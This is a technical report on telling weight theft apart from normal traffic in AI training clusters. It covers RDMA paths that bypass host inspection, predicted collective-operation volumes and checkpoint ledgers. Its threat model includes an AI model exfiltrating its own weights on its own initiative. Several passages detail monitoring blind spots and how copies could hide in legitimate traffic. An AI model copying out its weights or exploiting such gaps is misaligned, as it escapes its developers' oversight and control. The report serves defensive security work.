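# Telling theft of model weights apart from normal traffic in AI training clusters

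## Why a copy of the weights is hard to see in a training cluster

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. They can be copied like any other file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Theft of the weights, meaning unauthorised copying, is hard to detect during training because the computers that train a large model constantly exchange huge amounts of data, and even a complete copy of the model is small compared with that traffic.

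Weights are worth stealing because nearly everything a developer has spent on computing time, data and research ends up in them. RAND (2024), a US research organization, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief pays only the running cost. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but that is a much smaller secret that many employees share, and the structure of the weights may reveal it. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a competitor could offer the stolen model to customers at almost no extra cost. A thief can also use the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring, which is why governments as well as companies care about theft.

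RAND expected theft of frontier models to be easier to monitor or prevent because the models are terabytes in size. Whether their size helps depends on where in the data center the defender looks.

### The cluster's networks

A training cluster consists of thousands of accelerators, usually GPUs (graphics processing units), which do the arithmetic. They sit in servers, which are mounted in racks. Each server also has a host, which is an ordinary processor with its own memory and operating system. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides an AI data center into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. Different networks serve these zones.

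Within a server, a link called PCIe connects the GPUs to the host. GPUs in the same server or rack exchange data over much faster links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Data travels between racks over a fabric, a high-speed network of switches and links that commonly uses InfiniBand or an adapted version of Ethernet. A storage network brings in training data and carries saved copies of the model to disk.

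The front-end network connects the cluster to the outside world. It carries staff logins, incoming code and datasets, and outgoing results. A management network, which is easy to forget, connects to a small service processor on each server's motherboard. This processor works independently of the operating system, so administrators can restart or repair a machine remotely.

These networks differ enormously in speed. According to VentureBeat, NVLink has a combined bandwidth of 130 TB per second in one rack of NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 system, and 260 TB per second in the newer Rubin version. At the lower rate, 2 TB uses about 15 milliseconds of one rack's capacity.

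### Data that bypasses the host

Security software normally runs on the host, which works well for ordinary network transfers. According to documentation from CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, the kernel (the core of the operating system) receives the data, wakes the application waiting for it, and copies the data into the application's memory. Because all the data passes through the kernel, a firewall there can inspect or block each packet.

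Training clusters avoid sending data through the host's operating system because it is slow. Instead, they use RDMA (remote direct memory access), in which the network card reads and writes memory without the operating system handling the data. GPUDirect RDMA, which NVIDIA distinguishes from RDMA itself, lets the network card read and write GPU memory directly, so the data bypasses the host's memory too. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect Storage Design Guide* describes a similar direct path between GPU memory and storage. The weights can therefore travel from a GPU to another server, or to disk, without passing through any place the host's software would normally inspect.

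*JANUS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a conventional firewall cannot inspect the contents of RDMA traffic. RDMA has a control path, on which machines set up and close connections, and a data path, which carries the contents. Standard Linux tools such as iptables work in the kernel, which the data path bypasses, so they cannot capture its packets. Some systems check whether a connection may open but do not inspect what it carries afterwards.

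The machine that holds the data may have no record of the transfer. Tsai and Zhang (2019), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, studied one-sided operations, in which only the requesting machine runs any software and the other machine's network card responds on its own. The machine whose memory was read therefore has no record of who read it, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account.

More recently, part of the control path has moved off the host too. With GPU-initiated networking, a program on the GPU composes the transfer request and triggers it by writing to a register on the network card. *SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) notes that such a write is hard to tell from the many other memory operations in the same program. The standard profilers from NVIDIA and AMD report the network card's total traffic but cannot attribute it to a particular GPU or process.

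Newer tools make some RDMA traffic visible. Baydamirli and Unat built a tracer that records individual RDMA operations, including those that a GPU starts, and its host-side tracing slowed a common exchange among 128 GPUs by only 1.3 percent. But it is a performance tool that loads into the application under study, so it would probably be of little use against a program that an intruder started separately, or on a host that the intruder controls. Chen and colleagues instead ran their checks on a DPU, a network card with its own processors, and inspected RDMA packets at the full 200 gigabits per second of their test network. Their system controls which machines may perform which operations on each other's memory, but it does not recognise weights, so it would not stop a theft over a permitted connection.

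Network cards and switches count the bytes that pass through them, even when the host's software misses the traffic. These counts alone would reveal a stolen copy only if its volume stood out from normal traffic.

### The central sum

An invented training job, the reference job, makes the sizes concrete.

| Feature of the reference job | Value |
|---|---|
| Parameters (number of weights) | 1 trillion |
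| Size of the weights, at 2 bytes each | 2 TB |
| Replicas (complete copies of the model in training) | 64 |
| GPUs per replica | 256, or 16,384 in all |
| Time per training step | 20 seconds |
| Checkpoint (saved state of the run) | 14 TB every 30 minutes |

In each training step, every replica processes a different batch of data and calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change each weight needs. All replicas must make the same change to keep their weights identical, so they add their gradients together in an all-reduce, an exchange that gives every replica the sum.

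Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, estimate the size of a gradient as the number of parameters times the bytes per value. At 2 bytes, that is

1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 TB,

which is exactly the size of the weights. Avesani and colleagues are careful to separate this payload from the traffic on the network, which depends on how the machines carry out the exchange. With the usual methods each replica sends slightly less than twice the payload, or 2 × 63/64 times for 64 replicas:

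- one replica sends 2 × 63/64 × 2 TB ≈ 3.9 TB per step;
- 64 replicas send 64 × 3.94 TB ≈ 252 TB per step;
- a copy of the weights is 2/252 ≈ 0.8 percent of one step's traffic.

Each training step lasts 20 seconds, so the replicas send about 45,000 TB of gradients over the 180 steps in an hour. A stolen 2 TB copy of the weights is less than one part in 20,000 of that. The total traffic is even larger, because GPUs within a replica also send each other intermediate results.

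### Three places to look

A copy of the weights could show up inside the accelerator fabric, on the way to storage, or at the data center's outer boundary. The copy is the same size in each place, but the legitimate traffic around it is very different.

A 2 TB copy of the weights is hard to notice inside the accelerator fabric because traffic in a normal step could easily vary by 0.8 percent and already arrives in short, intense bursts. Recognising the contents would not prove theft either, since Guo and Tomlinson list parameter updates among the data that servers routinely exchange during training. There is also no obvious place to inspect the traffic. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), accelerator fabrics lack the inspection and enforcement points that existing security standards rely on.

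The total traffic for the whole cluster makes a copy seem harder to detect than it is, though. If each GPU has its own network port, its share of the gradient traffic is about 15 GB per step. Sending a full copy of the weights through one port would add as much traffic as that port's gradients produce in about 130 steps, or 43 minutes. A defender who knows how much traffic each port should carry therefore has a much better chance of noticing the copy than one who watches only the total.

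The storage network carries less traffic that could hide a copy of the weights. Every half hour, the reference job writes a 14 TB checkpoint containing the weights and the data needed to resume training. A copy of the weights is 2 TB, a seventh of that, and would be noticeable if the network carried only these writes, but programs also read checkpoints back for legitimate reasons. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware failures in these data centers occur daily and sometimes hourly, and a job that restarts after a failure has to load its saved state. Testing the half-trained model also requires loading the weights, which involves the same volume of data as a thief's 2 TB read.

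Storage also matters because a saved checkpoint doesn't change. Jain and colleagues consider weights less exposed in training than in later use, partly because the weights keep changing and stay within a few closely managed clusters. That seems right for weights in GPU memory, but it applies less well to a checkpoint, which the Foundation for American Innovation calls a portable copy of the model.

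The same 2 TB is conspicuous at the boundary, because a cluster that only trains sends out little besides logs, measurements of progress and test results. Sending 2 TB over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours at full speed, and the reference job doesn't normally need such a transfer. Watching the boundary is also cheap. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates the cost of devices that copy passing traffic so that outsiders can verify what a data center is doing. Detecting theft is a different purpose but involves much the same equipment. The estimated upfront cost is under 0.01 percent of the data center's cost at the boundary and roughly 0.2 to 1.5 percent for internal traffic, where the money would probably buy random samples rather than a full record.

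Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) build on this difference in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their draft standard, which aims to protect against the most capable states, places the systems with direct access to the weights in an isolated zone called a weight enclave and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it. They explicitly assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary.

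That assumption can fail. Some developers train one model across several sites, and Guo and Tomlinson give Microsoft's linked data centers as an example. If the reference job had replicas in two buildings, gradients would cross the boundary at every step and could hide a copy of the weights there too. Thiergart and colleagues rule this out by keeping each enclave within a single facility and using encrypted physical media to move anything too large for the limit, though they concede that training across sites may then be infeasible. A cluster that also serves customers sends out more data. The boundary also has to cover every way out, including the management network, because monitoring only the front-end network would miss a copy that left by another route.

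### The threat model

A defender has to plan for three kinds of thief. The first is an outside intruder who breaks in over the network or through a supplier. The most capable intruders that Thiergart and colleagues consider run operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The second is an insider, meaning an employee, contractor or administrator who already has some access, perhaps including the right to read checkpoints. The third is an AI model that copies out its own weights or another model's on its own initiative. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous AI agents as insiders for this reason. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a model that tries to exfiltrate itself as a form of insider threat, but the first version of their draft has no measures specific to it because, they argue, defences against states already address much of the same threat.

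The three look much alike to someone watching the network, because each has to move the data through the same switches and exits. They differ most in what they can do without arousing suspicion. An insider may read checkpoints as part of the job, and so may a model that runs experiments for the developer. An insider with physical access could also carry a disk out of the building, which no network measurement would catch.

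The thief also may not have to move all 2 TB. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief who is willing to repair the model afterwards can compress it well below the size its owner stores. The 2 TB figure is useful for comparing volumes, but an alarm threshold of 2 TB would be too high.

The defender should also assume that the thief already controls some machines inside the cluster. A compromised host can report whatever the thief wants, so its logs cannot show that it is safe. Readings from switches, boundary equipment and network cards with their own processors are harder to falsify. NVIDIA says that its own DOCA Argus monitoring software, which runs independently of the host, keeps detecting threats even when the operating system has been compromised. But Guo and Tomlinson warn that network cards and service processors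 run their own firmware beneath the operating system, and that attacks on it can get around many of the usual security controls. It is therefore safer to compare counts from devices under separate control, such as a server's network card and the switch at the other end of its cable, than to rely on either one alone.

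## Predicting the traffic of collective operations

A defender can calculate most of a training job's traffic before the job starts, because the job's configuration fixes what the traffic depends on: the size of the model, how the job divides the model among GPUs, and the algorithm for each exchange. Most of the bytes travel in collective operations, in which all the GPUs in a group exchange data together.

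The reference job's model is dense, meaning every token passes through all the weights. It has 128 layers, which process the text one after another, and represents each token as a list of 25,600 numbers. Each replica occupies 32 servers with eight GPUs each and processes 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step.

### Traffic between replicas

Data parallelism means training several replicas side by side on different data, as the reference job does. Each GPU holds only a 256th of the model, so in the all-reduce it needs to combine its gradients only with those of the 63 GPUs that hold the same part in the other replicas. With the usual ring algorithm and d replicas, each GPU sends

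parameters on the GPU × bytes per value × 2(d − 1)/d.

Avesani and colleagues explain where the last factor comes from. The GPUs form a logical ring, and each one splits its gradients into d equal chunks. In the reduce-scatter phase, every GPU sends one chunk at a time to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After d − 1 rounds, each GPU holds one chunk that contains the total for all replicas. In the all-gather phase, the finished chunks travel around the ring for another d − 1 rounds, until every GPU has all of them. Each GPU has then sent 2(d − 1) chunks. For the reference job:

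- 1 trillion parameters ÷ 256 GPUs ≈ 3.9 billion parameters per GPU;
- 3.9 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 7.8 GB of gradients;
- 7.8 GB ÷ 64 ≈ 122 MB per chunk;
- 2 × 63 chunks × 122 MB ≈ 15.4 GB sent per GPU per step.

Adding more replicas hardly changes this figure, which cannot exceed 15.6 GB however many there are. Sending gradients at 4 bytes per value, however, doubles the traffic. The communication library may also arrange the GPUs in a tree instead of a ring, especially for small messages. The total across all GPUs stays the same, but a GPU with none below it in the tree would send 7.8 GB, and one with two below it would send about 23 GB.

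Some jobs save memory by storing only a slice of the weights in each replica and collecting the rest over the network when needed. Avesani and colleagues put the traffic of the most thorough version, called ZeRO-3, at about 1.5 times that of ordinary data parallelism, which would be 23 GB per GPU per step here. Two-thirds of that traffic is weights, so a tool that detected weights on the network would raise an alarm at every step of such a job.

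### Traffic within a replica

Pipeline parallelism divides the layers of a replica into consecutive stages. The reference job has 32 stages of four layers, one stage per server. Each stage passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the next stage, and later passes gradients back. To keep all the stages busy, the job splits its 64 sequences into 64 micro-batches of one sequence each. The activations for one micro-batch take up 4,096 × 25,600 × 2 bytes, or about 210 MB.

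*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every GPU in a stage sends the full set of activations to its counterpart in the next stage. A GPU in the middle of the pipeline would then send 27 GB per step, counting both directions, which is more than it sends in gradients. Training software can avoid this duplication by having each of the eight GPUs send an eighth of the data, which cuts the total to 3.4 GB per GPU. The reference job does this, but a defender who assumed the wrong setting would misestimate this traffic by a factor of eight.

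Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, here among the eight GPUs of a server, which must repeatedly combine their partial results. According to Li and colleagues, each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and two in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Recalculating activations to save memory adds another two. With six all-reduces per layer, four layers and 64 micro-batches, each GPU in the reference job takes part in 1,536 all-reduces per step. It sends 2 × 7/8 × 210 MB ≈ 367 MB in each, or about 564 GB per step.

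That is 37 times the gradient traffic, but it stays on the fast links inside the server, so it is not counted at the network ports or at any switch outside the server.

### Predictions against measurements

Li and colleagues compared their calculations with real training runs of GPT-style dense models, using eight set-ups with up to 64 GPUs. Two set-ups trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other six are listed below.

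| Parameters | GPUs per tensor group × pipeline stages × replicas | Total GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 2 × 4 × 2 | 16 |
| 3 billion | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 |
| 39 billion | 4 × 4 × 2 | 32 |
| 39 billion | 8 × 2 × 2 | 32 |
| 76 billion | 4 × 8 × 2 | 64 |
| 145 billion | 8 × 8 × 1 | 64 |

For models of 39 to 145 billion parameters, the predicted traffic volumes closely matched the measured ones. Tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99 percent of the bytes in every experiment. Predicted computation and communication times were about 95 percent accurate.

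The traffic also had a regular on-off rhythm. Li and colleagues recorded one GPU during a step of the 145-billion-parameter run and found that it alternated between sending data and computing. Each micro-batch produced one block of traffic in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, and the blocks lasted about the same time throughout training.

These results are encouraging, but they provide the least evidence about gradient traffic, which is the traffic a defender can see most easily. Most of the runs had only two replicas, for which the factor 2(d − 1)/d is exactly 1, so they hardly tested how gradient traffic grows with the number of replicas. Li and colleagues argue that their conclusions still apply to larger jobs because gradient exchange takes up so little of the total time. That is a good argument about speed, but gradients make up most of the traffic that a defender sees at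 the network ports. The formula follows directly from the ring algorithm, so it should hold for 64 replicas, provided the defender knows the configuration.

Timing is harder to predict than volume. Avesani and colleagues trained a small model on up to seven GPUs, each in its own machine. By the formula, each GPU should send 1.7 times as many bytes with seven GPUs as with two, but the all-reduce took twice as long.

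The formulas also leave out packet headers, which a port's counters may include. *Understanding Intra-Node Communication in HPC Systems and Datacenters* (Tarraga-Moreno, Escudero-Sahuquillo and colleagues, 2025) checked its simulations against an InfiniBand cluster in which each packet carried 4,032 bytes of data and a 64-byte header. Headers of that size add about 1.6 percent to the data sent, enough to matter when the defender is looking for small differences.

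### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace part of a layer with several smaller networks, called experts. A small router picks one or a few experts for each token. Expert parallelism places the experts on different GPUs, so the GPUs have to send tokens to their experts and back. They do this with an all-to-all, a collective operation in which every GPU in a group may send different data to every other.

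If the router spreads tokens evenly over p GPUs and picks K experts for each token, each GPU sends K(p − 1)/p times the size of its activations in each all-to-all. Avesani and colleagues give the example of eight GPUs with 50 MB of activations each and one expert per token, where each GPU sends 43.75 MB. But the router chooses experts during training based on the text, so nobody can know the exact split in advance.

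In *MixNet*, Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured traffic among 128 GPUs in a production data center while training Mixtral 8×7B, which has eight experts per layer. The amount of data each expert received varied considerably from step to step, and a few pairs of GPUs carried most of the traffic. Expert parallelism produced about 30 percent of Mixtral's traffic and more than 80 percent of the traffic in two other models they profiled, so the traffic that is hard to predict can make up most of the total.

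Each expert layer normally has four all-to-alls per training step. The first two send tokens to the experts and back in the forward pass, and the other two do the same with gradients in the backward pass. Li and colleagues found that all four follow the same routes, reversed for the return trips, so measuring the first is enough to predict the rest. Their predictions for a model with 1.3 billion parameters were off by about 8 to 10 percent, somewhat worse than for dense models.

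Li and colleagues saw the traffic become steadily more even over the first 500 steps as the router learned to balance its load, but this may not last. In a small model described in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), the variation in load between experts fell below 2 percent, jumped to 6.5 percent around step 7,000, and then fell again. *Three Phases of Expert Routing* (2026) found that another model's router balanced its load more strictly early in training and loosened again later, although the load stayed close to even. Liao and colleagues also point out that traffic between individual pairs of GPUs can stay lopsided even when each expert's total evens out. A defender who tightened the limits as training went on would probably get false alarms.

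Upper limits are safer because they hold however uneven the routing is. A GPU never needs to send more than K copies of its activations in one all-to-all, which is 50 MB in the eight-GPU example. Liao and colleagues also found that all-to-all traffic stayed among the GPUs that share a block of layers, so the defender can list exactly which pairs of GPUs may exchange it, even though the volume for each pair is uncertain.

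### Bursts and silent pairs

Gradient traffic arrives in bursts. A port running at 400 gigabits per second could send the reference job's 15.4 GB in about 0.3 seconds and then might carry few gradients for the rest of the 20-second step. The peak rate of gradient traffic would be about 65 times the average. In practice, the job may start sending gradients before the backward pass finishes, which spreads the burst out.

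The most detailed study of this burstiness, *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It used a small image-recognition model trained on four machines without GPUs. When the machines sent their gradients to a central server, one machine's peak rate over 5 milliseconds was about 60 times its average. With the ring algorithm, the ratio was below 40 for intervals longer than 3 milliseconds. In the recorded traffic, each machine sent six bursts per ring all-reduce, three in the reduce-scatter phase and three in the all-gather phase, as the formula predicts for four machines.

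Collective operations produce bursts of traffic at every training step, so an alarm that reacts to high rates would go off each time. But the bursts repeat. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (Long, Gao et al., 2026) analysed a trace from a model with 18 billion parameters training on 256 GPUs. Transfers competed for the same links 65,870 times, but in only 1,488 distinct patterns, and sending rates were steady 98.8 percent of the time. In the paper's simulations of mixture-of-experts models, rates were steady about 97.5 percent of the time.

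The set of GPU pairs that exchange data is even more regular than the timing. An older paper, *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023), calculated the traffic of dense models with up to 1 trillion parameters on as many as 3,072 GPUs. More than 99 percent of GPU pairs exchanged no data. For the largest model, the volume was about 300 GB between GPUs inside a server but only about 6 GB across the network. These figures depend on the hardware. With the same model on machines that each link 256 GPUs closely together, only 2 percent of the all-reduce traffic crossed the network.

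In the reference job, a GPU in the middle of the pipeline exchanges data with only 11 of the other 16,383 GPUs: seven in its own server, two neighbours in the ring and two in the pipeline. The expected volume for every other pair is zero, so even a small transfer between them would stand out. But the defender's list of expected connections has to be complete. Li and colleagues left a synchronisation between the first and last pipeline stages out of their volume analysis because its traffic was negligible. If a defender also left it off the list, it would look like an unauthorised connection.

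### What breaks a prediction

Restarts are the most common disruption. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the cluster-management software company Lablup on a 504-GPU cluster, cites Meta's Llama 3 training job. That job ran on up to 16,384 GPUs, as many as the reference job, and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Larger jobs fail more often, and *SPARe* (2026) gives an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes at 96,000 GPUs.

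When a job restarts, traffic between all its GPUs stops. Reads from storage then surge as the GPUs load the last checkpoint, and the normal traffic pattern resumes. In Lablup's cluster, these reads averaged about 150 GB per second. Automatic retries typically came 11 minutes apart, and only four of 12 series of retries succeeded, so a job that keeps failing can produce repeated surges.

Operators often replace a failed server with a spare. ByteDance keeps machines on standby, and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) notes that very few machines change when a job restarts. On the network, the failed server's traffic disappears and nearly identical traffic appears at a new address. The defender should accept the new address only if the cluster's scheduler, the software that assigns machines to jobs, has a record of the swap.

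A machine can also slow down without failing. The other GPUs then have to wait for it, so each step takes longer but transfers the same number of bytes. Lablup cites a study of large clusters in which 59 percent of jobs with 512 to 1,024 GPUs had this problem and finished 35 percent later on average. Bytes per step are therefore a better basis for comparison than bytes per second.

A job may also continue with a different layout. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes running with one fewer server until a replacement arrives. If the reference job lost one replica, the gradient traffic of each remaining GPU would change by less than 0.1 percent, but the ring would reconnect around the missing replica, creating new pairs of communicating GPUs. Changing the layout within each replica would affect gradient traffic much more. With half as many pipeline stages, each GPU would hold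 twice as much of the model and send about 31 GB of gradients per step instead of 15.

According to *LiveR* (2026), most production systems stop and relaunch a job to change its layout, and restarting can take nearly a minute even with 32 GPUs. A new traffic pattern that appears without a pause therefore deserves a closer look. It could also be legitimate, because LiveR is a method for changing the layout of a running job.

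Overlapping jobs cause a different problem, because a port that serves two jobs counts their combined traffic. Li and colleagues expect two jobs on the same link to each get about half its bandwidth, which lengthens their bursts but leaves the volume unchanged. Luangsomboon and colleagues point out that nothing coordinates the bursts of separate jobs, so the bursts can collide at a switch. If the switch then drops packets, the senders resend them, and the byte counts rise above the prediction.

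Evaluation runs, which test the partly trained model, load the weights and then run only the forward pass. Activations move through the pipeline in one direction, tensor-parallel groups exchange data as usual, and there is no gradient all-reduce. If a job the scheduler lists as an evaluation produces gradient traffic, or one it lists as training produces none, the traffic does not match the listed job type.

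Reinforcement learning is probably the hardest case. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the job adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a design with separate groups of machines for generating, scoring and training. Nobody knows beforehand how long the answers will be, so the time between updates and the volume of activations vary. The gradient traffic for each update stays the same because it depends on the number of parameters, not the amount of text. The job must also regularly send updated weights to the machines that write the answers, and this authorised transfer looks very much like a theft.

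### The expected-traffic table

The defender can put the results into a table that lists, for each job, every permitted source and destination with the expected bytes and timing. For a GPU in the middle of the reference job's pipeline, the entries would be:

| Source | Destination | Bytes sent per step | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| This GPU | Seven other GPUs in its server | 564 GB in total | Short bursts throughout the forward and backward passes |
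| This GPU | Its counterpart in the next pipeline stage | 1.7 GB | 64 transfers of 26 MB, in the forward pass |
| This GPU | Its counterpart in the previous stage | 1.7 GB | 64 transfers of 26 MB, in the backward pass |
| This GPU | Its neighbour in the ring, in another replica | 15.4 GB | Once per step, around the end of the backward pass |
| This GPU | Any other GPU | 0 | Never |

The GPU's network port should therefore send about 18.7 GB per step, plus headers and any traffic to storage. If the communication library runs several rings at once, the 15.4 GB may go to more than one neighbour.

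Network records can provide an independent check on the table. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed training jobs without seeing their configurations, using only records of each transfer's start time, duration and size, and the machines it connected. One minute of records was enough to identify 19 jobs on 2,880 GPUs. The method distinguished data-parallel pairs from pipeline pairs without error in five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, partly because pipeline transfers are all the same size. It also reconstructed the timing of a job to within 0.3 percent.

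The expected values should be calculated from the job's configuration, because a table learned only from past traffic would include any theft already in progress as normal traffic. The configuration needs protection too, since a thief who could edit it, or submit a job of their own, could list the stolen copy as an expected transfer.

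## Accounting for checkpoints and other authorised copies

A training job also moves data to and from storage, and sometimes to other groups of machines. These transfers are far fewer than the exchanges between GPUs, and each has a specific reason, such as a scheduled save or a restart. But they resemble theft more closely than any other legitimate traffic, because many put a complete copy of the weights on a new machine. A defender can keep a ledger of these transfers and look for data that it doesn't account for.

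### What a checkpoint holds

Most of a checkpoint is data needed only for training. Large jobs usually use mixed precision, meaning they do most of their arithmetic with 2-byte numbers but keep a second copy of every weight at 4 bytes, because the change from a single training step is often so small that rounding to 2 bytes would erase it. They also run an optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates. The usual choice, Adam, keeps two 4-byte running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares.

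| Part of the reference job's checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at working precision | 2 | 2 TB |
| Full-precision copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's running averages | 8 | 8 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that ByteDance uses to save and load checkpoints. These checkpoints also hold smaller items, such as the step number and the job's position in the training data, which hardly affect their size. In this system, the optimizer's data includes the full-precision copy of the weights, so if a defender restricted access only to the files labelled as weights, the optimizer files would still contain a more precise copy of the model.

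Published checkpoint sizes vary around 14 bytes per parameter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* leaves out the 2-byte weights, which a job can recreate by rounding the 4-byte ones. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, uses 15 TB for a 1-trillion-parameter model in its description of a storage test, but its *Benchmark Suite Results* page gives 18 TB. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection gives two very different sizes for the same model.

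| Checkpoint | Parameters | Size | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | 70 billion | 840 GB | 12 |
| MLCommons | 405 billion | 5.29 TB | 13 |
| MLCommons | 1 trillion | 15 TB | 15 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, early training | 501 billion | 7.7 TB | 15 |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, reinforcement learning | 501 billion | 14.5 TB | 29 |

A defender who knew only the number of parameters could therefore misjudge the expected size by a factor of two, so the defender needs to work it out from the job's own settings.

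### From GPU memory to storage

The reference job writes 14 TB every 30 minutes, an average of about 7.8 GB per second (14,000 GB ÷ 1,800 seconds). The actual traffic is much less even, because a checkpoint goes through several stages.

The job first assigns each GPU the data it will save. All 64 replicas hold the same weights, so the job needs to save only one copy. If the 256 GPUs of one replica do all the writing, each sends about 55 GB. If all 16,384 GPUs share the work, each sends less than 1 GB. The total is the same, but the amount expected from a single GPU differs by a factor of 64. ByteDance's system also writes a file listing where each piece of the model is stored, which the defender can use as an inventory.

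Each GPU then copies its share into the host's memory, and training continues while the upload runs in the background. In Reflection's system, the optimizer waits for these copies to finish before it changes any weights, so the whole checkpoint dates from the same moment. A separate program on each server does the uploading and can finish even if the training job crashes, so the ledger has to allow for checkpoints that reach storage when no job is running. Reflection notes that the same program could export other data, such as activations, which would need their own entries.

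Many jobs apparently save to the disks in their own servers first and send only some of those saves to shared storage. Lockwood (2025), in *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, studied 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs, using records from storage systems made by VAST Data, Lockwood's employer. One run, of a model with roughly 800 billion parameters, sent a checkpoint to shared storage every 40 minutes. MLCommons recommends saving about 20 times between failures, which it estimates is every 9.3 minutes on 16,000 accelerators. Lockwood attributes the longer interval to local saves usually surviving a crash, so that shared storage only has to cover the rarer loss of a whole server. Local saves never cross the storage network, so the defender has to protect the servers' disks separately.

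Uploads to shared storage in Lockwood's data ran at 50 to 200 GB per second. At those speeds, the reference job's checkpoint would take between 70 seconds and just under five minutes to upload. The storage network should carry no checkpoint writes for at least 25 minutes of every half hour, and a large write during that time needs an explanation.

The storage system also makes copies to guard against disk failures. HDFS, one of the file systems ByteDance uses, keeps three copies of each block of data by default, which would turn 14 TB into 42 TB of internal writes. The defender should count bytes where they enter the storage system, to avoid counting each checkpoint three times.

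Finally, the job deletes old checkpoints. The reference job writes 48 a day, or 672 TB, so it can't keep them all. However, Wan and colleagues note that jobs need to keep checkpoints from several points in training as a safeguard. Deleting a file moves almost no data, so network measurements can't confirm the deletion. The defender also needs a list of the files in storage, and should follow up on any checkpoint that is still there after its deletion date.

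Giving checkpoints their own storage makes checkpoint traffic easier to count. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how engineers sent checkpoints to hard disks and kept the many small reads of training data on faster drives. They did this to stop the two kinds of traffic from slowing each other down, but it would also help a defender, because nearly all traffic to the checkpoint disks would be bulk transfers that belong in the ledger.

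### Restarts, evaluations and other reads

A restart needs the whole 14 TB checkpoint, but the amount of data that leaves storage depends on how the job loads it. If all 64 replicas read the checkpoint separately, storage sends 896 TB. In Reflection's system, some GPUs read the checkpoint and pass it to the others over the fabric, so storage would send only about 14 TB. Reflection's main training run needed such a read about once every five hours.

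Evaluations and later stages of training read checkpoints even more often. Wan and colleagues counted how often jobs on ByteDance's platform loaded a checkpoint onto a different arrangement of GPUs from the one that saved it. In six months this happened 19,844 times for evaluations, 13,080 times for moves between training stages and 1,870 times for restarts. The count excludes restarts on the same arrangement, so it understates the number of restarts. Many thousands of these legitimate reads were by jobs other than the one that wrote the checkpoint. In the reference job, each evaluation would read only the 2 TB of weights.

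Conversion changes a checkpoint into a form that another job can use. ByteDance used to run separate jobs that downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result. These jobs took about 10 minutes on average for an evaluation and 31 minutes for a restart, and each left another copy of the model in storage. ByteDance's newer system rearranges the data while the job loads it, without leaving an extra copy to track. Conversion can also shrink the model, because systems that serve a model to users often store each weight in 1 byte. Converting the reference model for serving would then read 2 TB and write 1 TB. Every group of inference servers that runs the model then loads its own copy.

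Backups are easy to predict because they follow a schedule and have a known size, here 14 TB. But the defender also has to keep a ledger for the backup system, because a thief could read the weights from there instead.

Transfers between sites are slower. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that sending a full copy of a 1-trillion-parameter model between two regions of Amazon's cloud takes 87.5 minutes. In *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system that ByteDance uses, one group of machines at the remote site normally fetches each new version, and the others there copy it locally. The connection between the sites should then carry one copy of each version, and a second would need an explanation, such as a failed transfer. Under Thiergart and colleagues' proposed rules, large copies would travel on encrypted physical media, so the ledger would record a delivery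 instead of a network transfer.

### Weight updates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning produces the most frequent copies. According to Ye and colleagues, a job typically sends new weights to its answer-generating machines every few minutes to every few tens of minutes, and at large scale each update delivers terabytes of weights to thousands of GPUs.

The transfers can take only a second or two. In *fabric-lib*, Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025) sent the weights of a 1-trillion-parameter model from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in about 1.2 seconds. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports about 2 seconds for several terabytes across thousands of GPUs. Storage logs may not record these updates. In the system that the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, weights go directly from GPU to GPU without passing through host memory or storage. Licker and colleagues use one-sided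 operations, so software on the receiving machines is not notified that a transfer is taking place.

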